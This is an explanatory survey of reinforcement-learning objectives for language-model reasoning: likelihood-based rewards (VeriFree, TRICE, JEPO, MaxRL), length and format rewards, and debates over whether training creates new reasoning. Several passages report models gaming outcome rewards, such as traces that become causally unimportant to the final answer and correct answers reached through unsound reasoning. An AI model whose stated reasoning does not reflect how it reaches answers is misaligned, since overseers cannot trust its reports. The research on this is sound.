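Zhou and colleagues subtract a baseline from the reward in the trace term, which is the mean reward of the other rollouts on the same problem. Without this baseline, final accuracy was more than three points lower. They also cut the trace one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows. Cutting after the whole tag made training unstable.

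They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with training against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, the results were close:

| Model size | VeriFree | Verifier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |
| 4 billion | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| 8 billion | 67.2% | 65.9% |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8%, so most of the gain occurred whichever reward was used. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the verifier, because the baseline's reward included penalties for bad formatting and for answers longer or shorter than the reference.

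### TRICE and the logarithm

The gradient of log *p* is ∇p / p. For a single problem, it points in the same direction as VeriFree's gradient, so it favours the same traces. But dividing by *p* changes the weights across problems. A problem the policy solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. Phan and colleagues argue that without this correction, a model may "give up" on questions it cannot yet solve, because they contribute little to the gradient.

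The same gradient is also an average over the posterior, the distribution of traces given that the answer was *y\**:

posterior(z) = π(z | x) · s(z) / p

∇log p = the posterior average of ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y\* | x, z)

In the example, the posterior probability of A is 66%, its share of the correct rollouts. TRICE takes the answer from the end of the trace, so s(z) is always 0 or 1 and the answer term disappears. The posterior then contains exactly the traces that reach *y\**, in the same proportions as the policy produces them.

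This leads to expectation-maximization, the statistical technique that Xu also uses. For any distribution *q* over traces,

log p = E_q[ log π(z | x) + log s(z) − log q(z) ] + KL(q, posterior)

The E-step sets *q* to the current posterior, which makes the KL term zero. The M-step holds *q* fixed and adjusts the policy to raise the first term. The KL term can't fall below zero, so log *p* rises at least as much as the first term.

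The main difficulty is sampling from the posterior. TRICE stores one trace for each training question. In each round it samples a new trace from the policy, replaces the stored one if the new trace reaches *y\**, and then trains on the stored trace if it is correct. A hard question therefore keeps contributing to training after a single success. A refinement also lowers the probability of new traces that fail, which reduces gradient noise as accuracy rises.

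Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, tuning only a set of vectors placed before the question. The baselines included STaR, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces, and rejection sampling, which draws several traces per question and trains on the successful ones.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (27 varied tasks) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
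| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE found a correct trace for about 99% of the training questions in both cases, while STaR found one for 92% and 80%. But STaR also reuses old traces and always chooses the most likely token, so its lower scores are weak evidence about the objective. Rejection sampling beat TRICE on GSM8K, but *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that it also approximately maximizes log *p*, so that comparison is between ways of estimating the gradient.

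Xu's version takes the logarithm after averaging over the whole training set, whereas TRICE takes it problem by problem. Xu's version therefore divides the entire gradient by one number and gives hard problems no extra weight. Xu proves that expected reward never falls if the E-step is exact and the M-step improves its target, but the practical algorithm approximates both steps.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings the log objective into standard training with a small change to the advantage. Its method, MaxRL, divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the mean itself, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With one correct rollout in four, the advantages are +3 and −1, compared with GRPO's +1.73 and −0.58. This amounts to averaging over the successful samples instead of all samples. With few samples, a problem does not get the full weight of 1/p,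 because a group without a success contributes nothing. With 16 rollouts, a problem with a 1% success rate gets an average weight of about 14, not 100. More rollouts therefore reduce noise and also bring the objective closer to log *p*. MaxRL outperformed GRPO on every model and task tested, with up to a twentyfold gain in test-time efficiency on mathematics when a perfect verifier picked out the correct samples.

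Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer log *p* to *p*. For a single question, maximizing either is the same problem, and a flexible enough model could maximize both on every question at once. They also note that log *p* is a likelihood in the usual sense only if there is one correct answer. Their point about the optimum is right, but real training runs stop well short of it, so how much weight each objective gives to each question during training can matter, as the MaxRL results suggest. *RL2ML* (2026) uses one parameter to move the gradient from that of *p* to that of log *p* and beyond, and cautions that the gradient of log *p* is not necessarily best when rollouts are limited.

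### JEPO and the Jensen lower bound

Log *p* is awkward to estimate from samples, since the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. JEPO sidesteps this by moving the logarithm inside the average. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the result is a lower bound:

log E[ s(z) ] ≥ E[ log s(z) ]

A single trace now gives an unbiased estimate, and the gradient is

∇E[ log s(z) ] = E[ log s(z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y\* | x, z) ]

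The bound also follows from the expectation-maximization identity. If *q* is the policy's own distribution of traces, log π(z | x) and log q(z) cancel, leaving E[ log s(z) ]. The gap is then the KL divergence between the traces the policy writes and the posterior. In the example:

0.3 · log(0.30 / 0.66) + 0.7 · log(0.70 / 0.34) = 0.27

This is the difference between −0.89 and −1.16. The gap closes only if every trace the policy writes makes *y\** equally likely.

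Tang and colleagues narrow this gap by averaging s(z) over several traces before taking the logarithm. In the example, the bound rises from −1.16 with one trace to −1.05 with two and −0.97 with four. On MATH, a set of competition problems, four traces worked better than one. With Llama 3.1 models, the four-trace version roughly matched answer-only reinforcement learning at 8 billion parameters and modestly beat it at 70 billion, reaching about 70% on the test set.

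### Which traces each objective favours

All three objectives prefer a trace with a higher s(z), but they differ in how strongly, and in how much they train the answer instead. The gradients for the example's three adjustable numbers show this:

| Objective | Choosing A over B | Correct answer after A | Correct answer after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.147 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| log p | 0.359 | 0.066 | 0.273 |
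| E[ log s(z) ] | 0.316 | 0.030 | 0.560 |

The row for log *p* is the row for *p* divided by 0.41, so both push most strongly toward choosing trace A. The Jensen bound pushes most strongly toward giving the right answer after trace B, which uses the bad method. This is because JEPO's answer term has a weight of 1 after every trace, while VeriFree's has a weight of s(z).

The Jensen bound also penalises variation across traces in the probability of *y\**. Suppose one policy's traces make *y\** 90% likely half the time and 1% likely the other half, while another policy's traces always make it 30% likely. The first policy has the higher *p*, 0.455 against 0.30, but its average log-probability is lower, −2.36 against −1.20, so the bound is higher for the second.

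In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 on MATH. Greedy accuracy is measured on answers built from the most likely token at each step, and sampled accuracy on answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the reference answer a higher probability, and it reaches its minimum of 1 when that probability is 1.

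| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer, right or wrong | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| s(z) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| log s(z) | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| None (fine-tuned on answers, no trace) | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

The choice of reward barely affects greedy accuracy, but it strongly affects how the model spreads its probability. A reward of s(z) hardly distinguishes between giving the right answer a 1% chance and a 0% chance, whereas log s(z) falls without limit as that chance approaches 0%. Training on log s(z) therefore teaches the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer, which lowers its accuracy when it samples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this explains why an earlier test by Tang and colleagues found log-probability rewards weak on MATH.

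### Several wordings of one answer

If the reference answer is 8/5, a good verifier also accepts 1.6. VeriFree's reward counts only the probability of the reference string, so it is no longer equivalent to answer-only reward. This can even reverse the ranking of traces. Suppose trace A still leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, but four out of five of those answers are decimals. Then s(A) is only 0.18, and trace B gets a higher reward if it leads to a correct answer 20% of the time, always written as a fraction. The answer term counteracts this by training the policy to use the reference's notation, but it has little weight when s(z) is low.

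An exact remedy would add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers. Tang and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and that listing every equivalent answer may be impossible. They also concede that answer-only reward is better where a good verifier exists. Zhou and colleagues tried a partial remedy by collecting verified alternative answers for a mathematics dataset, and accuracy improved slightly. In their main runs, they limited the problem by keeping only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

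Tang and colleagues ran an experiment on 22,000 problems from the Numina mathematics collection and estimated that their algebra program could not check at least 40% of the answers. Answer-only training raised accuracy but did not make the reference answers more likely, presumably because it rewarded any form the program accepted. JEPO made the reference answers more likely and also scored slightly higher when a 70-billion-parameter model judged the answers that the program had rejected, especially on the uncheckable problems. Using JEPO only for groups in which no rollout passed the program's check combined the strengths of both methods.

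Newer methods sample answers again. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) has the policy write its own answer, then measures how likely the policy would be to produce the reference answer given the answer it wrote. An answer that is equivalent to the reference but worded differently should score high, and a partly consistent one should get partial credit. The reward relies on the policy to recognize equivalence, so the policy's misconceptions can affect the score. *DARL* (2026) also starts from the probability of the reference answer but encourages the policy to give diverse answers.

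### Long answers

The probability of a long text is tiny even when every token is likely. If one trace makes each token of a 200-token proof 90% likely and a better trace makes each 92% likely, s(z) is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the first and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the second. The better trace makes the proof about 80 times as likely, but the difference in reward is too small to learn from. The logarithms, −21.1 and −16.7, are easy to tell apart.

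Kwiatkowski and colleagues confirmed this on a collection of mathematical proofs. With s(z) as the reward, the Llama model's perplexity stayed at its starting value of 3.62. With log s(z), it fell to 3.04, the same value that ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs reached without any reasoning. The trace also shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, so reinforcement learning with the log reward had in effect become ordinary fine-tuning.

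Part of the cause seems to be that, before training, shorter traces tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference answer. But the same was true on MATH, where the traces shrank at first and then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. Penalties for short traces, or for drifting from the original model, kept the traces long but made the results worse. Training the model first to write proofs after a trace also kept the traces long, but final performance only matched fine-tuning.

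In Tang and colleagues' experiments, JEPO did outperform fine-tuning on proofs, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their runs were about ten times as long and used larger batches, so traces may start to help with proofs only after much more training. Both teams measured the probability the model assigned to the reference proof, and neither checked whether the model could write a valid proof.

Another way to handle length is to average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, as the 2025 method RLPR does. This keeps the reward on a usable scale, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. If one word decides whether a long answer is right, that word counts no more than any other. In the proof experiments, this reward did nearly as well as log s(z), and the traces also collapsed.

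### High likelihood after unsound reasoning

None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning is correct. In the multiplication example, the rollout with two cancelling errors would probably earn nearly full reward, because its trace ends with the correct answer, 408.

JEPO also risks teaching the model to ignore its own reasoning. Zhou and colleagues imagine a trace that miscounts and concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. JEPO's answer term still trains the model at full weight to write 6 after that trace, while VeriFree's answer term is weighted by s(z), which is small here. JEPO's trace term does discourage the bad trace, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the mismatch occurs. But Tang and colleagues found that JEPO worked better on MATH when they cut the weight of the answer term to 0.01 or less. They suspect that at higher weights the model memorized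 answers regardless of the trace. On proofs, a weight of about 1 worked better, perhaps because a trace that outlines a proof still leaves most of it to write.

Phan and colleagues observed a similar mismatch. In a design they discarded, a second model proposed traces after seeing the correct answer. This model learned to imitate the policy's reasoning almost to the end, including the mistakes, and then insert the correct answer. Its KL divergence from the policy was 0.61 over the entire reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer. VeriFree and JEPO avoid this copying because the policy never sees *y\** while writing the trace.

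The reward may also become less informative as traces grow. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, scored traces of increasing length on two question sets. As traces got longer, the rewards for those ending in right and wrong answers became more similar, and rewards varied less within groups, which weakens GRPO's signal. The paper also offers a proof that the rewards converge, but the proof assumes that the trace-specific part of the reward becomes similar across long traces. That assumption is most of the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence.

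Their remedy skips many questions on which the model is very uncertain before reasoning, and penalizes length when all of a group's traces are long and receive similar rewards. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 58.0% across seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR. After 320 training steps, it had generated 62% fewer tokens. It scored 2.7 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, possibly because it steers training away from hard problems that need long reasoning.

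Kao and colleagues also reproduce an earlier comparison from the RLPR paper, in which VeriFree did worse than in its developers' tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, VeriFree averaged 49.4%, compared with 52.0% for a verifier model, 52.6% for a rule-based verifier and 53.6% for RLPR.

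## How reasoning changes when only the answer is scored

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the content of its reasoning, but the reasoning changed a great deal. To measure this, three people listed ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the count of these words rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

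Over the same run, accuracy rose most on the hardest problems. R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels and stayed there. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

Two trends in one run can't show that reflection produced these gains. The word list also includes "but" and "however", and DeepSeek reports a count of the words, not a rate, so longer traces would raise the count even if the model reflected no more often per page.

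R1-Zero also mixed languages within a trace. DeepSeek suspects this is because the base model's pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. A reward for correct answers does not favor staying in one language. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually worsened during training unless the team added a reward for consistency.

### When traces get longer

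*Kimi k1.5* reports that responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which it calls overthinking. The longer responses were more accurate but took more compute to generate. Since k1.5's published update does not divide by length, the bias toward long wrong answers that such division causes can't be the whole explanation for the growth.

Growth in trace length also depends on the starting model. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from another reasoning model, then trained both with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The models' own traces grew until they reached the limit of 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell, because traces cut off at the limit never reached an answer. The share of traces over the limit levelled off below 100%, so the limit seems to have acted as a crude length penalty.

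Yeo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer-only reward without first fine-tuning it. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", did not become noticeably more common. Output length fell, then rose again, but never exceeded the base model's. As length rose, the policy also moved closer to the base model, so they suspect that the KL penalty caused the rise by pulling the policy back toward the base model. They suggest that the model was too small to develop long reasoning quickly, or had seen too many short solutions in pretraining.

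### Rewarding recovery

Some of the added length is useful, because a policy that backtracks can recover from a mistake. The Kimi team argues against value functions on these grounds, since a value function would penalize the mistake, while a reward for the final answer reinforces the mistake and its correction together.

Suppose, for example, that partway through a trace the policy is equally likely to take a sound step or a faulty one. The sound step leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. After the faulty step, the policy notices the mistake 20% of the time. When it notices, it succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise it always fails. The faulty step therefore leads to a correct answer 16% of the time, and the average over both steps is 53%. The table shows the credit for each part of a rollout that goes wrong, recovers and succeeds.

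| Part of the rollout | Answer-only reward | Exact step-level value function |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | +0.47 | −0.37 |
| Noticing the mistake | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Finishing correctly | +0.47 | +0.20 |

Answer-only reward reinforces the faulty step in this rollout but discourages it on average, because most rollouts with that step fail and each failure gives it a credit of −0.53. Across all rollouts with the step, its average credit is 0.16 × 0.47 − 0.84 × 0.53 = −0.37. This is the same as with the value function, because a baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the average gradient. The exact value function doesn't discourage recovery either, since noticing the mistake gets the most credit.

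So the argument does not show that answer-only reward teaches more recovery on average. A weaker version still holds, because learned value models are inaccurate, especially on long traces, and may punish a promising detour by mistake. The Kimi team also notes that the goal is to do well on new problems, where the policy will make errors and needs practice in fixing them. But neither kind of credit is designed to provide that practice, and the team's warm-up examples of reflection and backtracking provide it more directly.

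The same arithmetic shows when rewarding recovery also rewards detours. If the policy became so good at repairs that the faulty step also led to success 90% of the time, both steps would have an average credit of zero, and training would not discourage the detour. If the detour raised the success rate to 91%, perhaps because rechecking the work catches other slips, training would favour it even if it doubled the length of the trace. Answer-only reward discourages a detour only if the detour makes a correct answer less likely, for instance by using up the available tokens.

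When Yeo and colleagues gave less credit to tokens further from the final answer, their model branched more often, quickly abandoned approaches that didn't work immediately, and became less accurate. They attribute this to the early steps toward a right answer getting too little credit.

Forcing a model to reflect more can also lower its accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by answer-only reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. They then forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, such as when it started a new section right after a formula, and its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. When they instead inserted the word whenever it was among the five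 most likely next tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Harder problems may have led to more insertions, which would make the insertions look more harmful than they were. Still, the trained model uses the word about as often and does better, so the benefit seems to come from reflecting at the right points.

### Why easy problems matter

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies theoretically how rewarding only the answer can produce step-by-step reasoning. In its task, chain identification, the model is given the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, for example A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S, and a starting point, such as B. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that is the end of the chain containing the starting point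 (here D) and 0 otherwise.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this task in a single step for chains of every length. One layer is enough if the model writes out intermediate points. But a model can earn nearly full reward without taking the direct route. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct one that does so while wandering for arbitrarily long, mostly stepping backward and almost never leaving its chain.

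According to the main theorem, training still finds the direct route if some fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, however long the chains are. The policy then learns to step forward almost every time, in a training time that grows with the square of the chain length. It can also follow chains from starting points farther from the end than any in training. If every training problem instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, a companion theorem shows that the policy stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with chain length.

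This happens because long attempts by an untrained policy carry almost no information. Suppose that at each step the policy has a 10% chance of jumping to an unrelated point and otherwise steps forward. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. From three steps away, it answers correctly 86% of the time, and cutting the chance of a jump to 9% adds 1.2 percentage points. From 100 steps away, it answers correctly 50% of the time, and the same cut adds about 0.003 points. Jumps also explain the preference for the direct route, because each needless step is another chance to jump. The wandering model avoids this pressure only because it almost never jumps.

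The proof assumes a single-layer transformer with simplified attention, where only the attention weights are trained, using exact gradients. The model must initially favour stepping forward slightly and have a real chance of switching chains, and it is not allowed to repeat the point it has just written. The positive theorem also excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is an artefact of the proof. In small experiments, they dropped most of these assumptions and found the same pattern.

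They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations, then tested it on problems of complexity 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning a problem needs.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked much better than training on problems as hard as the test's. A control experiment showed that greater variety did not fully explain the gain. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the policy needs a range of difficulty. The Kimi team had arrived at a similar practice through experience, starting with easier problems because the early policy solves very hard ones too rarely to learn from them. The team also sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, so a problem the policy solved 20% of the time came up four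 times as often as one it solved 80% of the time.

### Traces that barely affect the answer

Chain identification can't be solved without intermediate steps, but many tasks can, and on those a model trained with answer-only reward may rely little on its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks and measured two properties of its traces. For causal importance, they cut the trace off at each token and compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full trace. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and tested whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

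Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was close to zero on 18 tasks, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before reasoning. On a matrix task, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

When Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly, it did about as well as with reasoning, or better, on the tasks where both measures had ended up low. This is consistent with the policy gradient, because if the answer is equally likely to be right after any trace, the reward doesn't push the policy toward one trace over another. The models were small and the tasks fairly short, though, so the result may not carry over to problems that a model can't solve without writing out its work.

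### New reasoning or likelier reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates reasoning that the base model lacked or only makes existing reasoning more likely. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model when both get hundreds of attempts, the base model could probably already produce the trained model's solutions.

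Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models caught up with their trained versions, and then overtook them, as both were given more attempts per problem. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

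Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different problems. Raising the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% greatly improves pass@1 but hardly affects pass@256, which was already close to 100%. If the success rate on another problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%.

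With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. For the base model, 24 of 25 problems had at least one correct trace, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The base model also gave the trained model's traces a high probability, though they tested this on only two AIME problems.

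Several findings suggest that base models already have some of the reasoning ability seen after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts each. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself. DeepSeek notes that R1-Zero's base model had seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. Yeo and colleagues searched a collection of mathematical web pages for phrases typical of reflection and found many in forum threads, where people try several approaches and correct one another.

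The comparison by Zhang, Lu and colleagues complicates this account. They also built a hybrid that samples from the base model, except where the base and trained models disagree on the most likely next token, when it uses the trained model's token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The table gives the share of the 120 AIME problems solved.

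| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model loses its lead over the base model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the trained model suggests that the trained model's choices are better than its own pass@256 indicates, and that the loss of variety can be partly separated from the gain in accuracy. The trained model's gain in accuracy also did not come from favouring outputs that were already likely under the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried a sampling method that does this without training, and it did not consistently improve results on AIME.

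The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that the base model fails completely. Answer-only reward gives no signal on these tasks, though *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that they most need new reasoning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) addressed this by first rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed, then switching to all-or-nothing reward. After a long stretch with almost no full solutions, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and pass@k rose from zero to nearly 100%. All-or-nothing reward would not have been enough without the earlier partial credit.

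Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew what the models had seen, and they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided that the training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, where the base model still occasionally succeeded. Reinforcement learning also carried over to a new type of story problem if simple examples of it had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they had made up 0.1%.

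Much of what looks like new ability may be old skills in new combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to combine given numbers into a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and arithmetic expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models taught to reason only forward or only backward solve longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% and 50% respectively. A model taught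 both methods did better because training could select between them.

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might improve models more if they interacted with an environment over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, trained agents kept outperforming their base models as the number of attempts grew, across three training algorithms and several kinds of model.

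The dispute over whether training creates new reasoning is partly about the word "new". A language model gives nearly every possible trace some probability, so "new" can only mean too rare to find with a realistic number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new reasoning paths by improving steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, using only steps the base model could already do.

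## Rewards for length, format and language

An answer-only reward does not depend on the length or readability of the reasoning trace, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 300. Many developers therefore add reward terms for the trace's form, such as its length, tags or language. A program can compute these terms without judging the quality of the reasoning.

### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

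For each problem, the Kimi team samples a group of rollouts and notes the lengths of the shortest and the longest, counting trace and answer together. Each rollout then gets a number

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct rollout's length reward is λ. A wrong rollout's is λ or 0, whichever is lower. If all the rollouts have the same length, the length reward is 0 for all of them. In a group with correct and wrong rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the values are:

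| Tokens | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The team multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. Short rollouts gain reward only if they are correct, while long ones lose reward whether they are correct or not.

Since the scale is relative to the group, a problem that needs 20,000 tokens gets no penalty just for being hard. But the range of rewards doesn't depend on how large the differences in length are. If the shortest correct rollout has 1,000 tokens and the longest has 1,010, they still get +0.5 and −0.5.

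In preliminary experiments, the length reward could slow early training. The team therefore trained with the correctness reward alone at first, then added the length reward at a constant weight for the rest of the run. *Kimi k1.5* gives no reason for the slowdown, but the formula suggests one. With the correctness reward alone, a group in which every rollout is wrong contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. With the length reward, wrong rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get 0, 0 and −0.5, so their advantages are +0.17, +0.17 and −0.33, times the weight, and the update makes the two shorter ones more likely. Early in training, when many groups have no correct rollout, this pushes the policy toward short wrong rollouts before it has learned to use long reasoning.

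In *Adaptive Deep Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a model to choose between short and long reasoning. On problems that short reasoning usually solved, a correct short response earned a reward of 1.5 and a correct long one earned 1. On harder problems, they swapped the two values. The model already used mostly short reasoning at the start of training, and the full bonus might have made it stop using long reasoning altogether, so the team raised the bonus gradually from zero.

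After the main run, the Kimi team added a second phase of reinforcement learning to produce a model with short traces. This phase started from the model version that best balanced accuracy and length, applied the length reward again, and sharply reduced the maximum rollout length. A rollout that exceeded the new limit was penalized even if it might have reached the right answer.

The team also tried three ways of shortening traces without reinforcement learning. One averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning model. Another sampled eight responses per question and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. The third used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the shortest correct response to longer ones, including correct responses 1.5 times as long.

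### Adding and multiplying

Kimi k1.5 caps the length reward for wrong rollouts, which avoids a problem with simpler penalties. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.4 for every 1,000 tokens. A correct rollout of 4,000 tokens then gets 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, while a wrong rollout of 1,000 tokens gets −0.4, so the update would favour the wrong answer. This happens whenever the penalty for the extra tokens exceeds the reward for a correct answer.

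Multiplying the two rewards rules this out. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, do this for a model that reasons in rounds. At the end of each round, the model writes a summary, and in the next round it sees only the question and that summary. The reward is

correctness × ( 1 − ((n − 1) / 5)² )

where *n* is the number of rounds and 5 is the maximum. The efficiency term therefore counts rounds and not tokens. Wrong rollouts earn 0 however quickly they finish.

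The table compares the three designs, with a weight of 1 for the Kimi reward and, for simplicity, rounds of 1,000 tokens.

| Rollout | Plain penalty, added | Kimi k1.5's reward, added | InftyThink+, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1.6 | −0.5 | 0 |

The Kimi reward also ranks every right rollout above every wrong one, but only while the weight is below 2. Without the cap, at a weight of 1, the short wrong rollout would earn 0.5 and tie with the long right one.

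Yan and colleagues argue that multiplying the accuracy reward by an efficiency term keeps the model from learning to stop early and lose accuracy. This is true when comparing one wrong rollout with one right one, but training compares average rewards. Suppose a quick method takes one round and is right 60% of the time, while a careful method takes four rounds, which multiplies its reward by 0.64, and is right 90% of the time. The quick method earns 0.60 on average and the careful one 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58, so training favours the less accurate method. In their experiments, adding the efficiency term lowered the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.0% to 50.6%.

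GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also make a small length term much stronger than its weight suggests. If every rollout in a group is right, half of them in one round and half in two, the InftyThink+ rewards are 1 and 0.96. Their standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, even though these rewards differ only because of the number of rounds. The Kimi update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the effect of its length term stays proportional to the term's weight.

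### Tags and language

*DeepSeek-R1* gives equal weight to R1-Zero's accuracy reward and its format reward, which is for using the reasoning tags properly. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer with proper tags earns as much as a right answer without them. This should do little harm, because tags are much easier to learn than mathematics and the bonus cancels out once every rollout has them. DeepSeek imposed no other constraint on R1-Zero's traces because it wanted to see how the reasoning would develop by itself.

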